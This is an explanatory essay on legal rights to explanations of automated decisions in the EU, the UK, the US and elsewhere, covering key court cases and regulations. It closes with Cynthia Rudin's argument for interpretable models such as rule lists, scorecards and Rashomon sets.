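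In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation". This right covers both how the automated process works and its result in the person's case. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It must do so even if the system is complex.

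The judges reasoned much as Selbst and Powles had: people cannot properly use their right to contest automated decisions if they don't understand the reasons for them. The judges cited recital 71 but based the right to an explanation on the binding text of Article 15. The ruling rejects the claim that the GDPR provides only general information about a system. The right is still narrow, as Wachter and her co-authors argued, because it applies only to decisions that fall under Article 22.

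The phrase "actually applied" matters because the description CK received didn't fit what had happened to her. The judges held that the agency had to explain how it reached the real result and why that result differed from the one it had reported to her. A company therefore cannot satisfy the law by plausibly describing some other calculation.

The judges also ruled that sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The invented lender could tell its applicant that the loan would have been approved with 10,000 less debt, 10,000 more income or a home outside the postcode. Its actual letter would probably fall short because it left out the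 postcode.

A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that the GDPR prevents courts from applying such a rule. This compromise leaves individuals dependent on officials. CK did not gain a right to see the list of other people's scores, so if she doubted the agency's explanation, she would need an authority or a court to check it.

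### How national courts have applied the judgments

The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the credit industry within two weeks that general descriptions would probably no longer be enough and that explanations had to address the individual case. On 28 May 2025 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court applied the new standard to a separate 2018 complaint against an agency that had denied making automated decisions at all. According to the court in BVwG (2024), it emerged only during the proceedings that the agency had given companies scores of 2.02 and 2 for the complainant.

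According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the court rejected the agency's claim to trade secrecy because the agency had neither identified the secrets nor submitted them for review, despite repeated requests. It gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since limited who can make such a claim (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had requested a man's credit score in April 2019. It used scores to decide whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court ordered the credit agency to explain the score because it could have influenced such a decision. In June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling, holding that this possibility was not enough. It required a finding that somebody had made a specific decision, that the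 score had played a decisive part in it, and that the decision had significantly affected the man.

This follows the wording of the GDPR closely, but it can put people in a difficult position. A customer refused the option to pay by invoice may not know that a score was responsible, and may be asking the agency partly to find out. It would also hinder people like the complainant in the 2025 case, whose scores indicated "very good creditworthiness".

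German courts disagree about what a claimant must show about a score's influence on a decision. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the Bayreuth Regional Court presumed that when a company pays a credit agency for scores, the score strongly influenced its decision, unless someone proves otherwise. The Munich Higher Regional Court was stricter in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025). It saw no basis for an order against scoring unless the claimant could point to a decision that rested mainly on the score. The Bayreuth approach seems fairer, since the company and the agency know how they used the score and the claimant usually doesn't.

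### Three newer rights

Three later EU laws give people a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision.

| Right | What triggers it | What the person can obtain | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied | Since 25 May 2018 |
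| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision; a chance to respond; a review | Since 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision that an automated system makes or supports about someone who works through a digital platform | An explanation and a human contact; written reasons for serious decisions, such as suspending an account; a review | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
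| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk AI system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in the original Act; now uncertain |

If an officer at the invented lender seriously considers each score before refusing a loan, the refusal may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The applicant would then lose the right to an explanation that comes with Article 22, but would still have one under the Consumer Credit Directive, because the assessment involved automated processing.

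The same directive limits what a lender may consider. Article 18(3) requires the lender to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An applicant could argue that a postcode describes their neighbours' circumstances more than their own. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or most loans above 100,000 euros. Like any directive, it takes effect through national laws, so an applicant relies on the version their country has passed.

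The Platform Work Directive goes further for people such as delivery riders and drivers. A platform must give written reasons for suspending an account or refusing payment, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect. It must answer a request for review within two weeks. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, so a platform cannot leave that decision to a program, even if it explains the result.

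Article 86 of the AI Act covers the widest range of decisions. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in areas including hiring, education, public benefits, credit and policing. However, the Act applies only to AI systems, not to programs that simply follow rules written by people. If the invented lender's managers had chosen the formula's numbers themselves, Article 86 would not apply, but the GDPR would.

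Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere (Article 86(3)), so a lender does not face two overlapping duties to explain a single refusal. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides a right to an explanation. That seems correct for ordinary consumer loans, but the directive does not cover mortgages, so a mortgage applicant could still argue that Article 86 applies when an officer makes the final decision. The article is likely to matter most when a manager rejects a job applicant, or an official refuses a benefit, with the help of an AI system's ranking or score.

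It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus delayed the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a delay in those terms would leave its starting date at 2 August 2026.

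A company could respond that the delayed sections include Article 6, which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk. If that classification has no effect until December 2027, no system yet meets the condition in Article 86. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Both readings are reasonable, and until a court decides, a rejected job applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

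### Enforcement

CK won a final court ruling in 2019 but was still in court more than five years later. Few people will go to such trouble over a phone contract, so the value of these rights depends heavily on regulators.

On 30 September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications and, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, gave boilerplate answers to customers who asked why. *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, reports that Austria's regulator found the scoring by the credit agency KSV1870 in breach of both the ban on automated decisions and the agency's duties of transparency.

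A far larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

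The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 and had not given drivers all the information about them that Article 13 requires. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The fine shows that breaking Article 22 can be very expensive. The case gives less guidance on how good an explanation must be, because the main complaint was that no human had reviewed the decisions.

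The European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's national data protection authorities coordinate their work, has chosen recruitment for its joint enforcement action in 2027.

### A proposed amendment and the UK's new rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a separate Digital Omnibus on data law. The new text would list the cases in which an organisation may make solely automated decisions, instead of beginning with a person's right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. An applicant can now object that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan contract because lenders long managed without it, but that objection would fail under the amendment.

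The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. In October 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the original wording as the current law.

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its rules. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means without needing one of the three EU exceptions, as long as they have a lawful basis for using the data. They must also give people information about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The old restrictions largely remain for special categories of data, such as health and ethnic origin.

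EU and British rules may not feel very different to a refused borrower, because an EU lender can often rely on the contract exception and must then provide similar safeguards. The change matters more to credit agencies, which have no contract with the people they score. British courts may take account of judgments that the Court of Justice has delivered since the end of 2020, but they don't have to follow them. A British applicant can therefore cite *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but a British judge may not demand as much from the lender.

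### Explanations as evidence of discrimination

The GDPR helps people learn the reasons for a decision, but discrimination claims depend mainly on separate equality laws. EU directives forbid lenders from discriminating by sex or ethnic origin, and employers from discriminating on those and several other grounds. They also cover indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify the rule. This resembles disparate impact in American law.

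Under the directives, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the defendant, who must prove that it did not discriminate. Someone who knows only that a computer refused their application may be unable to establish those initial facts.

An applicant from group B who wants to challenge the hypothetical lender's postcode penalty needs to know that the postcode affected the decision and that members of group B are much more likely than members of group A to live in that postcode. An explanation under the GDPR should reveal the first fact. The right of access does not cover the second, because it concerns other people's data, but the applicant might find it in a census or persuade a court to demand it from the lender.

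A rule based on location can support a discrimination claim. In a Bulgarian district where most residents were Roma, an electricity company installed its meters six or seven metres above the ground, while in other districts it placed them below two metres. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnicity, and otherwise indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. Residents could see where the meters were, but loan applicants cannot see a postcode penalty inside a classifier unless the lender reveals it.

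An individual explanation can sometimes provide nearly all the evidence for a discrimination claim. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled on a credit company's refusal to lend to a man. The company's scoring system used statistics about groups, including sex, first language and area of residence. The tribunal found that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, and it prohibited the company from using the method. According to the expert's list, CK's data also included her sex and date of birth. If an agency had to admit that a different sex would have changed someone's score, the admission would be strong initial evidence for a discrimination claim.

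Equality law gives claimants much weaker rights to information than the GDPR does. An employer in Germany twice rejected Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, for the same job and would not explain why. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a court could count a refusal to disclose any information among the facts that suggest discrimination. The GDPR's right to an explanation is more useful to someone in her position, but only if the decision was automated.

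Statistics can also shift the burden of proof without any explanation of an individual decision. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer used a pay system that its workers could not understand. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the system did not discriminate if a woman showed that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earned less on average than men. When a system uses a proxy such as postcode, approval rates for the two groups would probably help a claimant more than a perfect explanation of one refusal.

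The Commission's 2025 proposal could make explanations harder to use as evidence. It would let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try to refuse an applicant on this ground if the applicant wants an explanation mainly to sue for discrimination, and a court would then have to decide whether that counts as abuse.

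## What the law requires in the United States and elsewhere

European law puts the right to an explanation in privacy rules and covers discrimination in separate statutes. The United States covers both in a single act, but only for credit. No general federal statute gives Americans a right to know why a program turned them down for a job or an apartment, so what they can find out depends heavily on who made the decision and in which state.

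### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally forbade lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds, and gave applicants who were refused credit the right to know why. The Senate committee wrote in its report that lenders would be effectively discouraged from discriminating only if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. The committee also wanted applicants to learn where their finances fell short and to have a chance to correct mistakes. Vredenburgh's 2022 case for informed self-advocacy rests on much the same interests.

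A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives specific reasons or explains how to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons given must be the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. The lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach the pass mark on its scoring system.

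The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to repayment. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

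It accepts two calculations for picking the principal reasons from a scoring system, along with any other method that gives similar results. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average among people who scored at or slightly above the threshold, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Suppose the invented lender has these figures:

| | Income | Debt | Postcode | Total |
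|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 3.5 | −2.2 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Average of all applicants | 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant loses 0.8 points on postcode and 0.5 on income, and does slightly better on debt. The postcode is therefore the main reason, and the lender was wrong to blame debt in its letter. Compared with all applicants, the applicant loses 1 point on income and 0.5 on each of the other factors, so income is the main reason. A lender that wants to avoid drawing attention to the postcode can therefore choose the second comparison, although it would still struggle to justify leaving the postcode out.

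Courts have taken the requirement for specific reasons seriously. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a finance company refused a man a car loan, telling him that his credit references were "insufficient", wording from the regulator's sample form. A federal appeals court held that the company had told him little more than that he had failed to meet its standards.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 adds duties when a lender relies on a credit agency's report. The lender must name the agency, disclose any credit score it used and list the key factors that lowered the score. It must also tell applicants that they have the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it. The key factors explain the score rather than the refusal, so listing them does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the commentary on Regulation B. The 1970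 Act also requires employers to give a person a copy of a background report before rejecting them because of it.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

The lender in the example can find its reasons by subtraction, but a lender using a large neural network cannot. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. Post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so the bureau added in a footnote that a lender using them must be able to check their accuracy, which it thought might be impossible for some models.

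A second circular, in September 2023, warned lenders against simply choosing the closest reason on the sample form. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of what they had bought, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The lender would have to say more about which purchases had counted against the customer.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars only interpreted existing duties, so the statute still requires specific reasons. Neither the statute nor Regulation B makes an exception for complex models, and the federal retreat from disparate impact does not remove the duty either. Refused applicants can still sue, and a court can award an individual up to $10,000 in punitive damages beyond any actual loss.

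The withdrawal makes it easier for a lender that uses rough post-hoc explanations to argue that no current federal guidance requires it to validate them. The best reply is that the commentary still requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered, and a lender that has never checked its explanations doesn't know whether they do.

### Secret scores and due process

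When the government makes the decision, people can also invoke their constitutional right to due process. Two American courts applied this right to secret scores within a year of each other and reached different results.

The first case concerned COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe (now Equivant) developed it to help corrections officials decide on supervision and treatment. The program combines a person's criminal record with answers from an interview and rates their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The company treats the weight given to each factor as a trade secret. In 2016, the year of the judgment, a separate dispute began over whether the tool's errors fall more heavily on black defendants.

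Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because its workings were secret.

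In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument. It reasoned that he could check his own interview answers and the public records that went into the score, and that the trial judge had relied on other evidence and said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for a sentence. Reports containing a score must warn the judge that the weights are secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that studies have questioned the tool's treatment of minorities.

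The second case, *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), concerned a program that rated teachers by how much their pupils' test scores improved. The school district used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. The software company SAS kept the equations and code secret even from the district, which did not verify the ratings. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them. Correcting one teacher's rating could change other teachers' ratings, so the district did not correct individual ratings.

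The district asked the federal court to reject the teachers' claims without a trial. The judge rejected some claims but let the due process claim go forward, because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. The judge reasoned that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

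Some differences between the cases help explain the results. A Houston teacher could lose their job because of a low rating alone, whereas the Wisconsin judge had other grounds for Loomis's sentence. The teachers had evidence that an expert couldn't reproduce the scores. They also needed only to show that their claim deserved a trial, while Loomis was trying to overturn his sentence.

The courts also disagreed about what a person must be able to check. The Wisconsin court thought access to the inputs was enough, while the Houston judge thought teachers needed to check the calculation as well. The Houston view is more convincing. If a programmer at the invented lender typed the postcode penalty as 10 instead of 1, an applicant could confirm their income, debt and address and still not find the mistake. Wisconsin's warnings don't solve this, because a judge who knows that a score may be unreliable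 still can't tell how far to discount it. Oddly, teachers facing dismissal got further with this argument than a man facing prison. However, neither decision binds courts across the country, and the Houston ruling never became a final judgment on the scores.

### Colorado's new law

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in consequential decisions, but replaced it before it took effect. The requirements that the legislature dropped include impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

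The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the Colorado AI Act, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers credit, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits, with partial exemptions for insurers and health providers. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date.

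The law applies whenever a program's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. A business therefore can't avoid the law just by having an employee make the final choice, as it may be able to under Article 22 of the GDPR. The program doesn't have to be AI, so the invented lender would probably be covered even if its managers had chosen the numbers in the formula themselves.

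Businesses must post a notice that they use such a program. Within 30 days of a refusal, they must describe the decision and the program's role in plain language. They must also explain how to find out who developed the program and what types and sources of personal data it used. The person refused can have wrong data corrected, but not a score or prediction, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the evidence and not simply defer to the program.

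Colorado's 2024 law would have required businesses to state the principal reasons for a decision. The new statute doesn't mention principal reasons, but it requires the attorney general to write rules on what businesses must disclose. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) restored the requirement to state principal reasons. It also required businesses to reveal any score or inference behind a principal reason, and the data that produced it. In one example, a landlord who demands a double deposit must tell the tenant that a program used their rental history and credit score to rate their risk of damaging property at 82 out of 100. Regulation B doesn't require a lender to reveal its own internal score, so on this point the draft went further than federal credit law.

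A revised draft followed on 6 October. It requires businesses to name their data sources and to disclose scores to people who ask for their data. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to both requirements on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber argues that the statute requires less detail about sources, and that people could use the scores to reverse-engineer a company's model.

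The Chamber also objects to the draft's presumption that a program's output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw argues that a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That's true, but the draft lets a business rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. As with the Bayreuth court's presumption about credit scores, the business is the side that has this evidence.

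The complaint about timing is stronger. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, comments were open until 26 October, and the office must adopt the rules before the law takes effect on 1 January. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at a hearing on 26 October objected to the short deadline and to possible conflicts with existing laws. The privacy group EPIC and its allies asked for stronger rules.

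A lender that sends a federal adverse action notice does not have to send a second one if the first also meets Colorado's requirements. Many lenders will probably have to add to it that they used a program and explain the applicant's rights under state law. Businesses may withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. A refused applicant can't sue over a missing explanation but can still sue for discrimination under existing law, and a disclosure might supply some of the evidence.

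### California and New York City

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions, and companies' duties under them also begin on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the rules cover fewer businesses and fewer systems than Colorado's law. They apply only if the company meets one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly 28 million dollars, and the program replaces human decision-making. A program is exempt if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

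People covered by the California rules get more information. Before using the program, the business must explain which categories of data affect its output and what role any human plays. Afterwards, the person can ask how the program processed their data, including its parameters, what output it gave and how the business used that output. The business must generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, although some hiring and admissions tools are exempt from this requirement.

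The rules may have little effect on credit, because California's privacy act exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers. Many refused borrowers will therefore still depend on the adverse action notice. The rules should help job applicants more, but an employer can avoid them by giving a trained manager real control over each decision. The applicant then gets a human judgment, which may be a good result, but loses the right to see the program's output.

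New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates a disparate impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, relative to the most successful group. The employer must publish the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

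If the employer that hired 50% of men and 30% of women had used such a tool to choose them, it would publish a ratio of 0.6 for women. It could keep using the tool because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, although it might face a discrimination claim. It would not have to give any rejected woman a reason.

The law also covers few tools. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the tool's output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion or overrides human judgment, and employers initially decide for themselves whether their tool qualifies. Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

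### Two lawsuits over hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection reached him at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he accuses the company of discriminating by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if the allegations were true.

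In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. The group could be very large, since Workday said employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. These rulings let the claims proceed without deciding whether the software discriminates.

The other lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold*, doesn't depend on proving discrimination. Two job applicants filed it in California in January 2026. They argue that Eightfold, which rates candidates for employers, is in effect a credit agency for job seekers, and that its reports fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Eightfold denies gathering data on candidates in the way they allege. The consumer bureau had supported a similar reading of the Act in a 2024 circular on hiring scores, but withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with the others.

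In Mobley v. Workday, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand records from Workday comparing results for older and younger applicants across many employers, which no single applicant could assemble. Much of this evidence may remain confidential, and it wouldn't show why an employer rejected any particular applicant.

If the Eightfold plaintiffs are right, an employer would have to show candidates their reports before rejecting them, and candidates could dispute errors. Candidates might still learn little about how Eightfold calculated a rating. The Act lets reporting agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" when people ask for their files, so a candidate would probably have to get the rating from the employer's copy of the report. A candidate could find out that the report listed the wrong degree, but not that the model favoured younger people.

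### Canada, Brazil, China and South Korea

All four countries have rights to explanations that are closer to the GDPR's than to those in American law. These rights mostly appear in privacy statutes and cover decisions made without human involvement.

Canada's federal government requires its departments to explain automated decisions, in more detail where the stakes are higher. A federal bill that would have given people a similar right against companies lapsed in January 2025, but Quebec has had such a right since September 2023. A company there that makes a decision solely by automated means must, on request, give the person the reasons and the principal factors behind it. The person can also put their case to an employee who can review the decision. "Reasons and principal factors" is close to the wording of Regulation B, but Quebec's rule covers every sector.

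Brazil's data protection law lets people ask for a review of solely automated decisions, including those about credit and work, and for clear information about the criteria. A company may withhold commercial secrets, but the data protection authority may then audit the system for discrimination. Withholding secrets doesn't carry that risk under Colorado's statute. A 2019 amendment removed the requirement that a human carry out the review, which may make it less useful.

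China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results to be fair. It forbids companies from offering people unreasonably different prices. Anyone seriously affected by an automated decision can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The law does not specify what the explanation must contain.

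Since March 2024, people in South Korea have had a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions and a right to refuse those that significantly affect their rights or duties. The explanation should cover the main types of personal data the system used and how they influenced the result. A separate AI law, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that provide high-impact AI, such as systems for hiring or loan assessment, to prepare to explain the main criteria behind a result as far as is technically feasible, even where a human makes the final decision. A Korean lender could therefore cite its model's complexity as a reason for explaining less. The American consumer bureau rejected that excuse in 2022, and Regulation B still contains no such exception.

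## The view that consequential decisions need models people can read

A lender whose neural network is too complex to yield specific reasons for its decisions could add software that explains the network, or it could stop using the network. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that lenders, courts and hospitals should stop using such models and build readable ones from the start. She argues that they would usually lose little or no accuracy by doing so.

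### The case against explaining closed models

A post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that if the imitation were perfect, the lender could make its decisions with the simple model and discard the original, so an explanation that people need alongside a closed model must be wrong somewhere. If the two models agree 90% of the time, for one applicant in ten the explanation accounts for a decision that the original model did not make.

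An explanation can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Suppose a program predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. An explanation based on race could closely match the program's predictions, and a defendant who read it would wrongly conclude that the program had used race.

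The argument for readable models is strongest against explanations that claim to describe a whole model. A narrower explanation, such as "you would have got the loan with 10,000 less debt", can be exactly true even of a network with millions of weights.

Rudin also argues that mistakes are harder to spot in complex models. COMPAS, the tool used to predict reoffending in the *Loomis* case, has more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake in their file (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three inputs, the figure would be 3%. Some of these mistakes change the score, and Rudin considers it procedurally unfair when two identical defendants get different bail decisions because of a typing error. Judges may also misunderstand what a score covers when they can't see how it was calculated. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of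 the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

### Rule lists, scorecards and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced this one from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
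2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 22 with two prior offences is too old for rule 1, but rule 2 applies, so the model predicts an arrest. If he were 24 with the same record, he would reach rule 4 and the model would predict no arrest. The difference may seem arbitrary, but he can at least see it and object to it.

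CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. Older algorithms add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 where five would do. CORELS instead rules out whole families of lists mathematically until it can prove that no better list remains, which took less than a minute on the Florida data.

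A scorecard adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, give an example that predicts whether credit card customers in Taiwan will default:

| Fact about the customer | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | −10 |
| Late with the latest payment | 5 |
| Late with the payment before that | 5 |
| Late with the payment five months earlier | 2 |
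| Made a large payment five months earlier | 2 |
| University education | 2 |
| Female | 2 |

The model predicts a default if the total is above 0. A man who was late with his two most recent payments, and to whom nothing else in the table applies, scores −10 + 5 + 5 = 0, so the model predicts that he will pay. A woman with the same record scores 2, so it predicts that she will default.

An additive model gives each input its own curve:

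score = f₁(age) + f₂(prior offences) + f₃(…) + …

A reader looks up one number on each curve and adds the numbers together. Curves are more flexible than a linear formula such as the invented lender's, which deducts the same amount for each 10,000 of debt. A curve could deduct nothing for small debts and a lot for large ones. In a model of reoffending, the predicted risk could fall with age and then level off. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recommends that shape and knows of no criminal justice model in which a straight line for age would be appropriate.

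A decision made by a long model can still have a short explanation. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has "at least four bad past trades", or who has both a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades, or who meets any of several hundred similar conditions. To explain a refusal, the lender only has to show the applicant one condition they met. That would suit an American adverse action notice, although an applicant who met three conditions could fix the one in the letter and still be refused.

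### The Rashomon set

To explain why an accurate model can also be readable, Rudin draws on the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing.

Let L(h) be the share of cases that model h gets wrong, let h* be the best model of its kind, and let ε be a small tolerance. The Rashomon set contains every model for which

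L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

If the best model is wrong 27% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model that is wrong at most 28% of the time. A large and varied set probably includes a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this can be proved. The main one is that every complex model has a simple model close to it, much as a shallow decision tree can approximate a deep one. A wide enough Rashomon set must then contain some of these simple models.

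*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) links the size of the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one to noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs don't determine. For example, two borrowers may have identical files, but one loses a job and defaults. No model can learn that from the files, so a very flexible one memorises chance outcomes and does badly on new cases. The analyst responds by restricting the search to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about as well as the best of them.

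Breiman believed that accuracy usually required complexity. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was really grading CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses each branch without checking whether the whole tree is the best available. Computers can now find much better trees in seconds or minutes.

The theory gives a reason to expect a good readable model for noisy data, but it can't guarantee one for a particular lender. The lender has to try to build one, and Rudin concedes that this takes more expertise and computation than training a closed model.

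### How much accuracy readable models lose

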